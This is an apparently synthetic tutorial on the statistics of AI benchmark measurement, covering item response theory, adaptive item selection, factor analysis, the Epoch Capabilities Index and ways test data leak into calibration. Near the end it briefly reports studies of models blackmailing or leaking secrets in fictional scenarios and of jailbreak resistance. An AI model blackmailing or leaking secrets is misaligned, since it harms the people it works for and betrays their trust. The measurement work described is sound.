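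The opposite error, a discrimination that is far too high, comes from having few models. If all the models above some ability happen to pass an item and all those below it fail, the fit keeps improving as the item's discrimination rises towards infinity. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this error by splitting their models into two random halves and fitting each half separately. The 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of it in the other half on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench, a similar set. Adding priors that discouraged extreme values raised the figures to 68% and 76%, so these items still lost about a quarter to a third of their apparent discrimination.

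Scores on a continuous scale carry more information than passes and fails. For some models, a tester can record the probability the model assigned to the right answer, or its success rate over many attempts. In simulations by Truong, Tu and colleagues, calibrating on such probabilities took 30 to 60 times fewer models than calibrating on single passes and fails. But they generated the probabilities from the IRT formula itself with very little added noise, so the reduction is likely to be smaller with real data.

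Mixing the two kinds of data is also risky because the same model can receive a higher ability from its pass-or-fail record than from its probabilities. Takayama and Shimizu had both kinds for 22 models, and the average probability of the right answer was systematically lower than the share of questions answered correctly. For example, a model that gives the right option a probability of 0.6 will usually choose it and get full marks.

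### Few models, many items and clustered abilities

Test publishers developed the standard fitting programs for human exams, which typically have thousands of test-takers whose abilities are roughly normally distributed. AI benchmarks have far fewer test-takers and far more items, and the test-takers' abilities may be skewed or clustered. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested how well these methods work on such data. They simulated tables of results under 18,000 conditions, using item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, and compared each method's estimates with the true values used to generate the data.

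One study compared four estimation methods. The two classical ones are marginal maximum likelihood and Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of values instead of finding a single best one. The third, variational inference, replaces the exact calculation with a faster approximation, and the fourth trains a neural network to produce the estimates. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks, and the methods that scaled up could give unreliable results when there were few models or when abilities were not normally distributed. The errors affected the ranking of the models as well as the estimated difficulty and discrimination of individual items, so a researcher can't assume that item errors will average out over a long test.

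When the calibration models fall into clusters with none between, the data may not determine an item's difficulty. Suppose ten models have abilities near −2 and all fail an item, while ten have abilities near 2 and all pass it. With a discrimination of 3, difficulties of −0.5 and 0.5 fit these results equally well. But for a new model with an ability of 0, the predicted chance of success is 82% with a difficulty of −0.5 and 18% with a difficulty of 0.5.

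Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, met similar problems with real data. They ran mirt, a standard program for marginal maximum likelihood, on results for 2,211 models on six benchmarks. It worked on the two benchmarks with fewer than 800 items but failed to converge on the other four, which had between 1,192 and 12,032. With that many models, too few test-takers can't be the cause. Qu and colleagues attribute the failures to ill-conditioned data, such as items that nearly every model gets right or wrong. In their simulations, py-irt, a program based on variational inference, was much less accurate than the alternatives. Their own algorithm ran at least 41 times faster than the quickest competitor on the six benchmarks, but speed doesn't resolve an ambiguity like that of the clustered models.

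According to Jiang and colleagues, the reliability of IRT depends on the sample size, and researchers need to check it with diagnostics for each use, but they do not advise against IRT. The split-half test by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues is one practical diagnostic. Another is to simulate a table with the same numbers of models and items as the real one and a similar spread of abilities, then see whether the chosen program recovers the values used to generate it. If it can't, a failed prediction may reflect a bad fit rather than a bad construct.

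### Choosing informative items

Once the items have been calibrated, a tester can score a new model with only some of them. The best items to use are those with the highest Fisher information at the model's current ability estimate:

I(θ) = a² P(1 − P)

An item provides the most information, a²/4, when its difficulty equals the model's ability. An item that the model will almost certainly pass or fail adds little. For the model with ability 0.80 in the earlier example, an item of difficulty 0.5 would add 0.24 to the total information, while an item of difficulty 3 would add 0.09. Adding the first item would cut the standard error from 1.31 to about 1.10.

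Discrimination makes a bigger difference, because the formula squares it. Reaching a standard error of 0.3 takes at least 45 items with a discrimination of 1, but as few as 12 with a discrimination of 2.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, based their Fluid Benchmarking method on this rule. After each answer, the method updates the ability estimate and then picks the most informative remaining item. They calibrated six benchmarks on 102 models and tested the method on six other models at many points during training. The calibration data excluded close relatives of the six test models.

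Hofmann and colleagues measured validity by how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that targets the same capability. Compared with a rival method with ten items per benchmark, Fluid Benchmarking cut the average error by about half, from 20.0 ranks to 10.1. Compared with a stronger rival with 143 items, its validity was practically equal (an error of 8.6 ranks against 8.7), but its scores varied far less from one point in training to the next (5.5 against 17.9). They credit the gains in validity to the IRT scoring and the gains in stability to the adaptive choice of items.

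Adaptive testing makes calibration errors more harmful. A rule that selects items for high discrimination will also favour items whose discrimination is overestimated, the same ones that lost most of it in the split-half test. The reported standard error is then too small. To guard against this, researchers can calibrate with suitable priors and check the short test on models not used in the calibration.

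### Several abilities, factors and components

A single ability may not be enough. The multidimensional form of IRT gives each model several abilities and each item a discrimination for each of them. With two abilities it is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d))

where d sets how hard the item is overall. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) describes a version for tests that combine pictures and text, with separate visual, textual and joint abilities.

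In this form, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. If an item has a₁ = a₂ = 1 and d = 1, a model with abilities 2 and −1 has the same 50% chance of success as a model with abilities 0.5 and 0.5. This assumption may be wrong for a task that needs both skills, such as reading a chart and then calculating with the figures. The zero and unit of each ability scale are again arbitrary, as is the direction of the axes. The researcher can rotate the axes and change the discriminations to match without altering any prediction, so a label such as "visual ability" depends on the choice of rotation as well as on the data.

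Multidimensional models also need more data. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports two- and three-dimensional fits on 14 smaller benchmarks, using a statistic that is close to 1 when independent runs of the fitting procedure agree. In 25 of the 28 fits, the worst value was above 1.1, and in one it reached 2.24. Some of that disagreement could come from runs settling on different rotations of the same solution, but the estimates were not usable as they stood. Hofmann and colleagues also tried multidimensional models and a single model spanning all six benchmarks, and both gave worse results than fitting each benchmark separately.

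Often the researcher has only one total per benchmark and no item-level answers. Common-factor analysis is the usual tool in that case. With one factor, it assumes that model m's standardised score on benchmark b is

x_mb = λ_b F_m + e_mb

F_m is the model's position on the factor, and λ_b is the benchmark's loading, or how strongly the benchmark depends on the factor. e_mb is everything specific to that benchmark, including noise. If the assumption holds, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. The 2PL has the same structure for passes and fails, with discrimination in place of the loading.

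Principal component analysis looks similar but serves a different purpose. A principal component is a weighted sum of the observed scores, with weights chosen to capture as much of their total variance as possible. The method has no separate term for variance specific to each benchmark, so some of that variance ends up in the component.

If three benchmarks each have a loading of 0.8 on a single factor, each pair correlates 0.64 and the factor accounts for 64% of the variance. The first principal component accounts for (1 + 2 × 0.64) / 3, or 76%. If the three benchmarks were uncorrelated, the first component would still account for a third of the variance, while a common factor would account for none. The gap narrows with more benchmarks. With 38 of them, all correlating 0.64, the component's share would be 65%.

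For validation, the more important difference is that a factor model can fail to fit the data. Four benchmarks have six pairwise correlations, and a one-factor model's four loadings can reproduce all six only if the correlations follow a particular pattern. A principal component exists for any table of numbers, so finding one is not evidence of an underlying ability. The choice of method can also affect how many dimensions a researcher reports. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied the same kind of test to their eight safety benchmarks, they kept three dimensions using factor analysis and two using principal components.

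### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also works from benchmark totals. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They predict model m's score on benchmark b as

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^−α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b its slope. The formula has the same shape as the 2PL, but the outcome is a percentage on a whole benchmark rather than the chance of passing one item. The slope also has a different meaning. A benchmark whose questions range from very easy to very hard has a shallow slope, because scores rise gradually with capability.

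Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, after excluding models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. About four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which use consistent settings, and the rest came from outside sources that often tested different models in different ways. The fitting procedure minimises the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on large parameter values.

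As in IRT, the scale's zero and unit were arbitrary, so they fixed both by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, scored 2.65. Under the formula, these correspond to predicted WinoGrande scores of about 83% and 93%. The public ECI applies the same method to continuously updated data but rescales the results, so its values look quite different.

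Using totals let Ho and colleagues include benchmarks that publish no item-level results, but it also makes the index depend on how developers group questions into benchmarks. If someone split one benchmark into two similar halves, its questions would count about twice as much. Difficulty is also uncertain for the newest benchmarks, where most models score close to zero. Ho and colleagues think the method probably overestimates their difficulty.

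The model's predictions explained on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. Both figures come from the scores used to fit the model, so they measure how well one number summarises the table, not how well it predicts new results. Even on these scores the errors had a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images.

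Ho and colleagues checked their capability score against outside data, METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time people need to do the task. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models, then predicted the time horizons of the rest with an R² of 0.85. Using GPQA Diamond, a science test, instead of the capability score gave an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. Six benchmarks did better than the capability score, but each shared at most 13 models with METR's data.

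That is encouraging evidence that combining benchmarks helps. But capability scores and time horizons have both risen steadily over the years, so release date would have been a harder baseline to beat than most single benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues also extended the trend in the best models' capability from September 2024, a date they chose as a hard case, and compared the forecast with what followed. The forecast was slightly too low, probably because models that reason at length before answering arrived just after that date. Such a forecast depends on the pace of AI development as well as on the quality of the score, so a miss in either direction would be weak evidence about whether the index measures capability.

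## Keep the test data out of the calibration

The capability score behind the ECI explained about 71% of the variation in benchmark scores, but it was fitted to those same scores. A fitted score nearly always does worse on results left out of the fit, and we can only measure how well it predicts by testing it on those results.

### Why a fit does worse on new data

Psychologists were measuring this drop by 1931. According to *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions* (Stone, 1974), Larson randomly divided the data from an educational study, built a prediction formula on one part and tested it on the other. Ten years later, Horst did the same with predictions of success in marriage and found that the size of the drop depended heavily on how the researcher built the formula.

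Herzberg (1969), in *The Parameters of Cross-Validation*, explains the cause. Regression finds the weights that best predict the criterion in the sample at hand, so it also fits that sample's quirks. A second sample has different quirks, and the correlation falls. One of the formulas Herzberg gives shows how large the effect can be. If n predictors are unrelated to the criterion and all the scores are normally distributed, a regression on N test-takers will still explain, on average, this share of the variance:

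n / (N − 1)

With 12 benchmarks and 30 AI models, that is 12/29, or 41%. On new models, the same weights would explain nothing.

The name "cross-validation" goes back to Mosier's contribution to a 1951 symposium. *Estimators of the Squared Cross-Validity Coefficient* (Drasgow, Dorans and Tucker, 1979) describes the procedure Mosier suggested, double cross-validation. The researcher splits the sample in half, fits a regression in each half, and uses each regression to predict the criterion in the other half. The correlations between predicted and actual results estimate how well such a regression would predict the criterion for new people.

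The drawback is that each regression uses only half the data. In one of the simulations by Drasgow and colleagues, with 12 predictors and 60 test-takers, Mosier's procedure estimated that the regression would explain about 26% of the variance in new cases, but a regression fitted to all 60 explained 35%. Holding out fewer cases at a time reduces this problem. Stone describes the extreme version, in which the researcher fits the model to all cases but one, predicts the one left out, and repeats this for every case.

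Selecting items causes the same kind of drop. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, and each has a true correlation of 0.20 with ability. In results from 48 models, the observed correlations will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.14. If a test maker keeps the 100 items with the highest observed correlations, those correlations will average about 0.45. When a new set of models is tested on the same items, the average will be about 0.20.

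Van der Linden and Glas point out in *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing* that adaptive testing has this problem too. One precaution is to calibrate the items twice, on separate groups of models, then use one set of estimates to choose items and the other to score models.

### Five ways to split the data

With human test-takers, researchers usually need to hold out only people. A table of AI results can be split into calibration and test data in at least five ways, and with each split, information about the test data can leak into the calibration by a different route.

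| What to withhold | How to do it | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Hide random cells, such as model D's answer to item 3 | D's other answers and other models' answers to item 3, which together make the cell easy to guess |
| Items | Hide an item's answers for every model | Similar items built from the same passage or template, plus the benchmark's format and marking rule |
| Benchmarks | Hide all of a benchmark's items for every model | Questions that another benchmark reuses, and the test models' results on everything else |
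| Model families | Hide every model built on the same base model | Item difficulties learned from other families, and training data that families have in common |
| Dates | Freeze the table on a chosen day and predict the results of models released later | Any choice of items or settings made with later results in view, and benchmark material in newer models' training data |

The order of work matters as much as the choice of split. The researcher should first group related data, such as items that share a passage or models that share a base model, and assign each whole group to either the calibration data or the test data. The researcher should then save a list of the withheld cells before any fitting, and compare predictions with the withheld results only once, at the end.

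Random splits ignore the grouping, so they are too lenient for AI results. A technical report by DST Group, an Australian defence research organisation, warns that cross-validation cannot detect this dependence between cases and may give an unrealistically optimistic result. It recommends splitting at each level of a hierarchy, which for AI would mean by family as well as by model. For data that arrive over time, it recommends a rolling window. A researcher might fit the score on results through June and predict the next three months, then refit it on results through September and predict the three months after that. The report adds that researchers may not know the right grouping in advance, which is a problem for AI because companies don't always disclose which base model they started from.

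A date split also has to sort results by when they became available. If someone tests an old model on a benchmark in October, a calibration with a June cutoff can't include that result, even though the model came out years earlier.

### Predicting a total that includes known answers

An item split can go wrong at the last step, when the researcher compares the prediction with the outcome. Many methods use a short test to estimate a model's score on a full benchmark that includes the short test's items.

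Suppose a benchmark has 100 items and a researcher sees a model's answers to 50 of them. The model gets 30 right, or 60%, so the researcher predicts 60% on the other half. The model gets 25 of those right, or 50%, so the prediction is off by 10 points. The researcher also predicts 60% for the whole benchmark, where the model's actual score is (30 + 25) / 100, or 55%. The same forecast now has an error of only 5 points because the total includes the 50 answers the researcher had already seen.

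If the researcher uses the actual answers for the observed items, the general rule is

error on the full benchmark = share of items unseen × error on the unseen items

If 90 of the 100 items are observed, a 10-point error on the other 10 becomes a 1-point error in the overall score, and if all 100 are observed, any method will have zero error.

Counting the observed items in the error can also make the worse of two methods look better. If one method uses the results on half the items and its predictions for the rest are off by 10 points, its error on the full benchmark is 5 points. A method that uses a tenth of the items and is off by 6 points on the rest has a larger error, 5.4 points.

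Krumdick and colleagues derive a more general version, for any prediction based on the observed answers. When the target is the full average, the expected squared error has three parts:

(error against the model's true success rate)² + sampling noise − 2 × share observed × covariance of the prediction with the observed average

The last part lowers the measured error whenever a prediction rises and falls with the observed answers, including those that were correct by luck. It disappears if the target contains only unseen items, and Krumdick and colleagues score every method on such a target.

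Correlations have the same flaw. If two halves of a test are uncorrelated but equally variable, each half still correlates 0.71 (1/√2) with the total.

### New models on known tasks

Krumdick and colleagues' April 2026 study shows how to split data carefully and what limits a careful split can still have. Their dataset, WILD, covers 65 models and 109,564 items from 27 benchmarks, which the team divided into 163 tasks, such as the separate subjects in MMLU. The team ran every model with the same testing software, so the dataset has none of the gaps that come with collecting published scores. They left out models that reason at length before answering, mainly because of their cost.

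The test went as follows:

1. The team randomly divided the models into 55 for training and 10 for testing, and did this 20 times.
2. It fitted a multidimensional IRT model to the training models' answers on all tasks. Each AI model received a general ability that affects every item, plus narrower abilities that matter more for some items than others.
3. It fixed the item properties and gave each test model 16 items from a limited set of tasks. The method chose the items one at a time, updating its estimate of the model's abilities after each answer.
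4. It predicted the model's average on 112 other tasks, using 128 held-out items from each.

The average error, under 7 percentage points with 16 items, fell below 6 with 128. Some of that error is unavoidable because a model's average depends on which items are sampled. If a model's true success rate on a task were 50%, a prediction of 50% would still miss its average on 128 sampled items by about 3.5 points. The team also taught the method to prefer items with short questions and answers, which cut the text needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 22,000.

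The team mainly compared the latent model with ordinary regression that penalized large weights, fitted separately for each target task. When the items were chosen at random, regression did best if they all came from a single task or if there were very many of them. When each method had a set of informative items chosen in advance, the latent model did better than regression until the set reached 1,024 items. Abilities that apply across tasks therefore help most when there are few answers, and a researcher who has plenty of answers and only wants the prediction may not need a latent score.

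The 112 tasks were new only to the test models. The method already had properties for each task, fitted from the training models' results. If the training models had all passed or all failed a task, the method predicted the same outcome for the test model. The rule for choosing the 16 items also used these fitted properties, so it could pick items that were informative about those particular tasks.

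None of this matters to a company that wants a cheap estimate of how its new model would do on established benchmarks. But a researcher who claims the abilities carry over to tasks no model has attempted would also have to remove the target tasks from the training models' data.

The random division of models is a second weakness. Seventeen of the 65 models belong to Alibaba's Qwen series, and a test group has only ten places, so every training group included at least seven Qwen models. A method could predict a Qwen test model well by learning how other Qwen models behave. This doesn't always work, since the hardest model to predict with few items was a small Qwen model specialised in mathematics. Near-duplicates are a bigger concern. If two of the 65 models were near-duplicates and one landed in the test group, the other would be in the training group 86% of the time (55/64), and copying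 its results would give an almost perfect prediction whatever the items measured.

The 20 repetitions don't solve this. *Resampling*, a section of a statistics textbook, explains that repeating cross-validation makes the average less noisy. But the repetitions tested the same 65 models about three times each, for 200 tests in total, and related models could be in both the calibration and test data every time. Leaving out one whole family at a time would be a stricter test.

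Krumdick and colleagues also tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a reasoning model that isn't in WILD. They used eight tasks for calibration and eight for testing, and found no significant loss of accuracy when the model reasoned before answering. This is encouraging for newer models, but they tested only one and, as before, the training models had answered the tasks.

### Known models on new items

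Predicting results on an item that no model has answered requires other information about the item. In *Beyond Scores* (April 2026), Zhang, Gong and colleagues use labels for the skills each item needs. They listed 35 mathematical abilities, including areas of knowledge such as algebra and mental processes such as multi-step problem solving. A language model labelled each of 2,599 items from three mathematics benchmarks with the abilities it required, and experts checked a tenth of the labels.

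The team then estimated the abilities of 41 models from 90% of a benchmark's items and predicted their answers to the remaining 10%, repeating this ten times. In a harder test, it estimated abilities on one benchmark and predicted answers on another. The team gave every unseen item the same neutral difficulty and discrimination, so only the labels distinguished one item from another.

The measure of success was the AUC, the chance that the method gives a higher probability to an item the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. Across the 41 models, the AUC ranged from 0.80 to 0.89 within benchmarks and from 0.77 to 0.86 between them.

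| | Krumdick and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Are the tested models new to the calibration? | Yes, but some have relatives in it | No |
| Had any model's answers to the target items been used in the fit? | Yes, those of all 55 training models | No |
| What distinguishes one target item from another? | Difficulty, discrimination and the abilities it draws on | Skill labels |

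Zhang and colleagues' split is therefore the stricter of the two on items. It still has a small leak, because the list of abilities came from reading all the items, including those later held out. The list could therefore reflect the subject matter of the test items, but not how any model had answered them. Two of the three benchmarks may also share some questions, because one is MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and another is drawn from MMLU itself.

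The baselines are a more serious problem. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with each model's overall accuracy and with one-ability IRT. Both had an AUC of exactly 0.5, which was inevitable because each gives a model the same predicted chance on every unseen item. A fairer baseline would use the labels without the ability profiles, predicting that an item will be hard for a model if items with the same labels were hard for models in general. If it predicted equally well, the profiles would have added nothing.

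The study's evidence for "criterion validity" also has the part-whole problem, here with complete overlap. The researchers correlated each estimated ability with the model's accuracy on the items that need it, but they had estimated the ability from those same items. Strong correlations would be expected whether or not the ability is real. Comparing abilities estimated separately from different benchmarks is a cleaner test, and it gave a median correlation of 0.66. Even that correlation could reflect general capability more than 35 distinct skills.

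Neither study shows that a score predicts how new models will do on new tasks. Combining their designs would come closer. A researcher could use one group of models to learn how skill labels relate to success, then estimate the abilities of a model from another family on familiar benchmarks. The researcher would then predict that model's answers on a labelled benchmark that nobody had yet run.

### Repeat every choice inside the split

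Splitting the data can keep the test results out of later steps only. Researchers often prepare the whole table before dividing it, for example by filling gaps or standardising scores, and this lets the test results influence the calibration data.

Suppose four models score 50 on a benchmark and a fifth, whose score the researcher is holding out, scores 90. A simple prediction for the fifth model is the benchmark's average. The average of the four visible scores is 50, so the error is 40 points. If the researcher calculated the average before hiding the fifth score, it is 58 and the error is 32. The error is smaller only because the average includes the held-out score. Standardising every score by the mean and standard deviation of the full table leaks information in the same way, although the effect is small when there are many models. It doesn't affect a plain correlation, which doesn't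 depend on the zero or unit of each scale.

Fitting factors before the split can distort the results more, because the score may then include the criterion it is meant to predict. For example, if five benchmarks are uncorrelated, each still correlates 0.45 (1/√5) with the average of their standardised results, because it is part of that average. A researcher who used the average to predict one of the five would find this correlation even though the true one is zero. The remedy is to leave the criterion out, refit the factors on the remaining data, and use that fit to score the test models.

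The same applies to choices that don't look like fitting, such as how many factors to keep or how strong a prior to use. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings that all have a true average error of 7 points, and chance moves each measured error by about half a point. If the 20 results vary independently, the best will have a measured error of about 6.1. Reporting that figure would make the method look almost a point better than it is.

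Stone's solution is a "two-deep" analysis. The researcher first sets aside the test cases, then splits the remaining data again and uses these inner splits to choose between the settings. Only the chosen setting is used to predict the test cases. If there are several outer splits, the researcher has to choose afresh in each one, even if the number of factors differs each time.

Krumdick and colleagues mostly kept to this principle. They chose three dimensions after a factor analysis and kept that number even when later checks on the test data favoured others in some conditions. But they used three dimensions in all 20 partitions, and nearly every model was in the test group at least once, so the factor analysis can't have been independent of every test group. The effect on the results is probably tiny because all that leaked was one whole number, but choosing hundreds of items that way would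 be much worse.

### Checking someone else's split

Calling data "held out" or "unseen" isn't enough to show what conclusions a test can support. These questions cover the main ways a split can fail.

| Question | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Did other models' answers to the test items enter the fit? | The result covers new models on known items, and says little about new tasks |
| Did the test models' own answers to other items help to fit the item properties? | The result covers new items for known models |
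| Does any test model share a base model with one used for fitting? | Ask for results with whole families left out |
| Do any test items share a passage, template or source with calibration items? | Ask for a split that keeps such groups together |
| Does the predicted total include answers the method had already seen? | Recalculate the error on the unseen items alone |
| Did the researcher standardise, fill gaps, select items or fit factors before splitting? | Ask for those steps to be repeated inside each split |
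| Did the researcher choose between settings by their results on the test data? | Treat the reported error as too low until someone tries the chosen setting on fresh data |
| Does the baseline give every test item the same prediction? | An AUC of 0.5 for that baseline is automatic, so ask for a stronger rival |
| In a split by date, did any calibration result become available after the cutoff? | The study is a reconstruction and not a forecast |

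## Allow for noise, narrow ranges and related models

After a fair split, researchers usually use one number to summarize how well the predictions match the held-out results. Whether a given number is a good result depends on how many items the test had, how much the models differed and how many of them were closely related.

### Four measures of success

| Measure | Definition | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
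| Mean absolute error | The average gap between prediction and result, ignoring its direction | Whether there were a few very large misses, and whether guessing the average would have done as well |
| Log-loss | The average of −log(probability given to what actually happened) | Whether a few confident mistakes account for most of it |
| Area under the curve (AUC) | The chance that a success received a higher predicted probability than a failure | Whether the probabilities themselves were right |
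| Out-of-sample R² | 1 − (sum of squared errors ÷ sum of squared distances of the results from their average), on held-out data | How large the errors were in points |

Mean absolute error works well for totals but badly for single answers, because it can reward overconfidence. Suppose a model solves 70% of tasks of a given kind. An honest forecast of 0.7 for each task misses by 0.42 on average, while a forecast of certain success misses by only 0.30. Log-loss favors the honest forecast, which has an expected loss of 0.61 using natural logarithms, compared with 1.39 for a forecast of 0.99.

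Mean absolute error counts one miss of 20 points the same as ten misses of 2. Root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives large misses more weight. For normally distributed errors it is about 1.25 times the mean absolute error, and a much higher ratio suggests a few bad misses. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports both for model families left out of the fitting. The lowest root mean squared error was 1.92 and the lowest mean absolute error was 1.50, a ratio of 1.28.

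AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving every probability leaves it unchanged. It can also be high when the predictions use no information about the items. If one model solves 90% of items and another solves 50%, predicting each model's own success rate on every item gives an AUC of 0.74 across the two. Calculating the AUC separately for each model removes this effect.

A pre-registered plan should name the measure used to compare methods, because that choice can decide which method performs better. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared several factor structures on held-out answers from a public leaderboard. A structure with one general factor above several narrower ones had a higher AUC than a single factor (0.94 versus 0.90), but also a slightly larger mean absolute error (0.24 versus 0.23).

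R² is negative if the predictions do worse than predicting the average result every time. It also differs from a squared correlation, because predictions that are all exactly 10 points too high correlate perfectly with the results but have an R² below 1.

### The error that no score can remove

Classical test theory, as Truong and Koyejo describe it, treats an observed score as a true score plus random error. The true score is the average over imagined repetitions of the test. Even a perfect prediction of the true score would therefore differ from the observed score by the random error.

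Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% and the test has 128 held-out items. The standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 128) = 4.05 points

The average absolute error is about 0.8 times that, or 3.2 points. This figure is calculated from the binomial formula and assumes independent items. An error of about 7 points, like the one Krumdick and colleagues found with 16 calibration items, should therefore be compared with a floor of about 3 points, not 0.

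Independent errors add as squares, so the remaining error is roughly √(7² − 3.2²), or 6.2 points, rather than 7 − 3.2. A much longer held-out test would reduce the measured error only from 7 to about 6.2, while a score that predicted perfectly would reduce it to 3.2.

The floor on average error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items. At 70% accuracy, it is 6.5 points with 32 items and 1.6 with 512. If a study with 32 independent items per test reported an average error of 3 points at that accuracy, the most likely explanation would be a leak, or a total that included answers the method had already seen. Expected log-loss also has a floor, which is 0.61 for tasks with a 70% chance of success.

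Items that share a passage or template raise the floor. The usual adjustment multiplies the sampling variance by the design effect:

1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of questions about industrial maintenance, is an extreme case, with about 45 questions for each underlying rule and a correlation of about 0.90 between results within a rule. The design effect was about 40, so thousands of questions carried as much information as about 130 independent ones. At 75% accuracy, the 95% interval grew from ±1.2 points to ±7.5, and the benchmark could not separate three leading models.

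*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) checked ordinary intervals against fresh draws of problems from GSM-Symbolic, which contains many versions of the same school mathematics questions. As the problems came from fewer sources, the interval stayed about 13.5 points wide while the true spread of scores tripled, so the share of held-out draws inside the interval fell from 99% to 54%. Widening the interval by the square root of the design effect, with ρ estimated from earlier results, raised that share to between 93% and 98%.

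### Correcting a correlation for noise

Noise in either measure weakens the correlation between them. Charles Spearman published a correction in 1904 that estimates what the correlation would be without it:

observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the score × reliability of the criterion)

If the observed correlation is 0.60 and the reliabilities are 0.9 for the score and 0.6 for the criterion, correcting for noise in both gives 0.60 ÷ √(0.9 × 0.6), or about 0.82. This estimates how closely the two underlying properties are related. Anyone using the score in practice will be using the noisy version, so the relevant correction for them is for noise in the criterion alone, which gives 0.60 ÷ √0.6, or about 0.77.

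Spearman's correction misleads when the reliability figure is wrong. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. Results for the two behaviours correlated 0.54, which implies a reliability of 0.70 for the combined measure. Among 21 models, this measure correlated −0.44 with a score for factual and scientific knowledge, so the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse. If the knowledge score has a reliability of 0.97, the correction turns −0.44 into −0.53. But a model could really be prone to blackmail and not to leaking. If so, 0.70 would understate the reliability, and the correction would be too large.

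Dividing by a reliability also widens the confidence interval. The 95% interval for the original correlation runs from −0.85 to +0.09. After the same correction, it runs from −1.03, which is impossible for a correlation, to +0.11. Reports should therefore give both the original and corrected correlations, each with its interval.

The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If the same AI grader marks both tests, its biases can raise the observed correlation, and the correction then raises it further.

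### Narrow ranges

A correlation also depends on how different the models are. Suppose a score correlates 0.80 with a criterion across all models, and a researcher then looks only at a group whose scores have a fraction u of the original standard deviation. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, and the researcher selected the group by score, the correlation becomes

0.80u ÷ √(1 − 0.80² + 0.80²u²)

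With half the spread (u = 0.5), the correlation is 0.40 ÷ √0.52, or about 0.55. It is lower because there is less variation to explain, even though the predictions are just as accurate.

R² falls for the same reason. The plain average that explained 77% of the variation in Zhu's professional benchmarks had a root mean squared error of 0.474 standard deviations. If the errors stayed that size among models with half the spread in results, R² would be about 0.1. Reliability would also fall, for example from 0.90 across all models to 0.60 in a group with half the spread in scores, because the noise would stay the same.

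The formula can be used in reverse to estimate the correlation across all models from the correlation within a narrow group. That estimate doesn't show how well the score separates the models within the group, which is what a company choosing between this year's best models needs to know. For that purpose, Zhu recommends comparing models released at about the same time, because a ranking of models released months apart largely follows release date.

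A narrow range alone should shrink a correlation towards zero without reversing it. *BenchScope* (2026) compared scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about stories. The correlation was about +0.5 across a wide range of model sizes, but −0.68 among 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Those models came from a selection that over-represents well-known ones, so the figure may not hold more widely. Still, something besides the narrow range must have contributed to the reversal, perhaps training that improves one skill but weakens the other.

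In the extreme case, saturation, nearly every model scores close to 100% and the remaining differences are mostly noise. If all models have a true accuracy of 98% on a 128-item test, predicting 98% for each gives an average error of only about 1 point but no information about which model is better. A new benchmark has the same problem if nearly every model scores close to 0%. Zhu cites a study by Akhtar and colleagues that found nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated, with saturation more common among older ones.

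When many models get the top score on the criterion, this can hide a relationship that a harder test would reveal. Wang and colleagues compared scores on AgentHarm, which measures whether models carry out harmful tasks, with models' resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). With one jailbreak template, half of the 22 models refused everything, and the correlation was 0.50 after adjusting for knowledge. Averaging over three templates left no model with a perfect score and raised the correlation to 0.72. But removing the ceiling may not explain the whole increase, because one of the added templates gave a correlation of 0.70 by itself.

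### Related models are not separate cases

Wang and colleagues' results also show that correlations across a small number of models can be misleading. Reliability was at least 0.96 for every benchmark with enough items to check it, so adding items would have made little difference. Among the first seven models, AgentHarm safety correlated −0.64 with the ability to recognise harmless behaviour as harmless, which looked like a trade-off between caution and judgement, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. In a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18, the correlation was at least 0.5 in either direction.

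Adding more models doesn't always help much, because many are variants of one another. Hardy and colleagues analysed more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard and point out that many are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. A score that predicts one variant well will probably predict others from the same base model well for the same reasons.

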